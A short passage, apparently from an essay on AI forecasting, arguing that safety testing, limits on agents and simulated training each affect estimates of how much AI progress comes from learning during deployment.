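Longer safety tests, stricter limits on what agents may try, and repeated pauses should all lower forecasts of learning from deployment. Rapid progress on computer use from training in simulated copies of websites and applications should lower them too, but it would be evidence of faster AI progress overall, with a smaller share coming from deployment. Forecasters therefore need separate estimates of how quickly AI will improve and how much of that improvement will come from its users.
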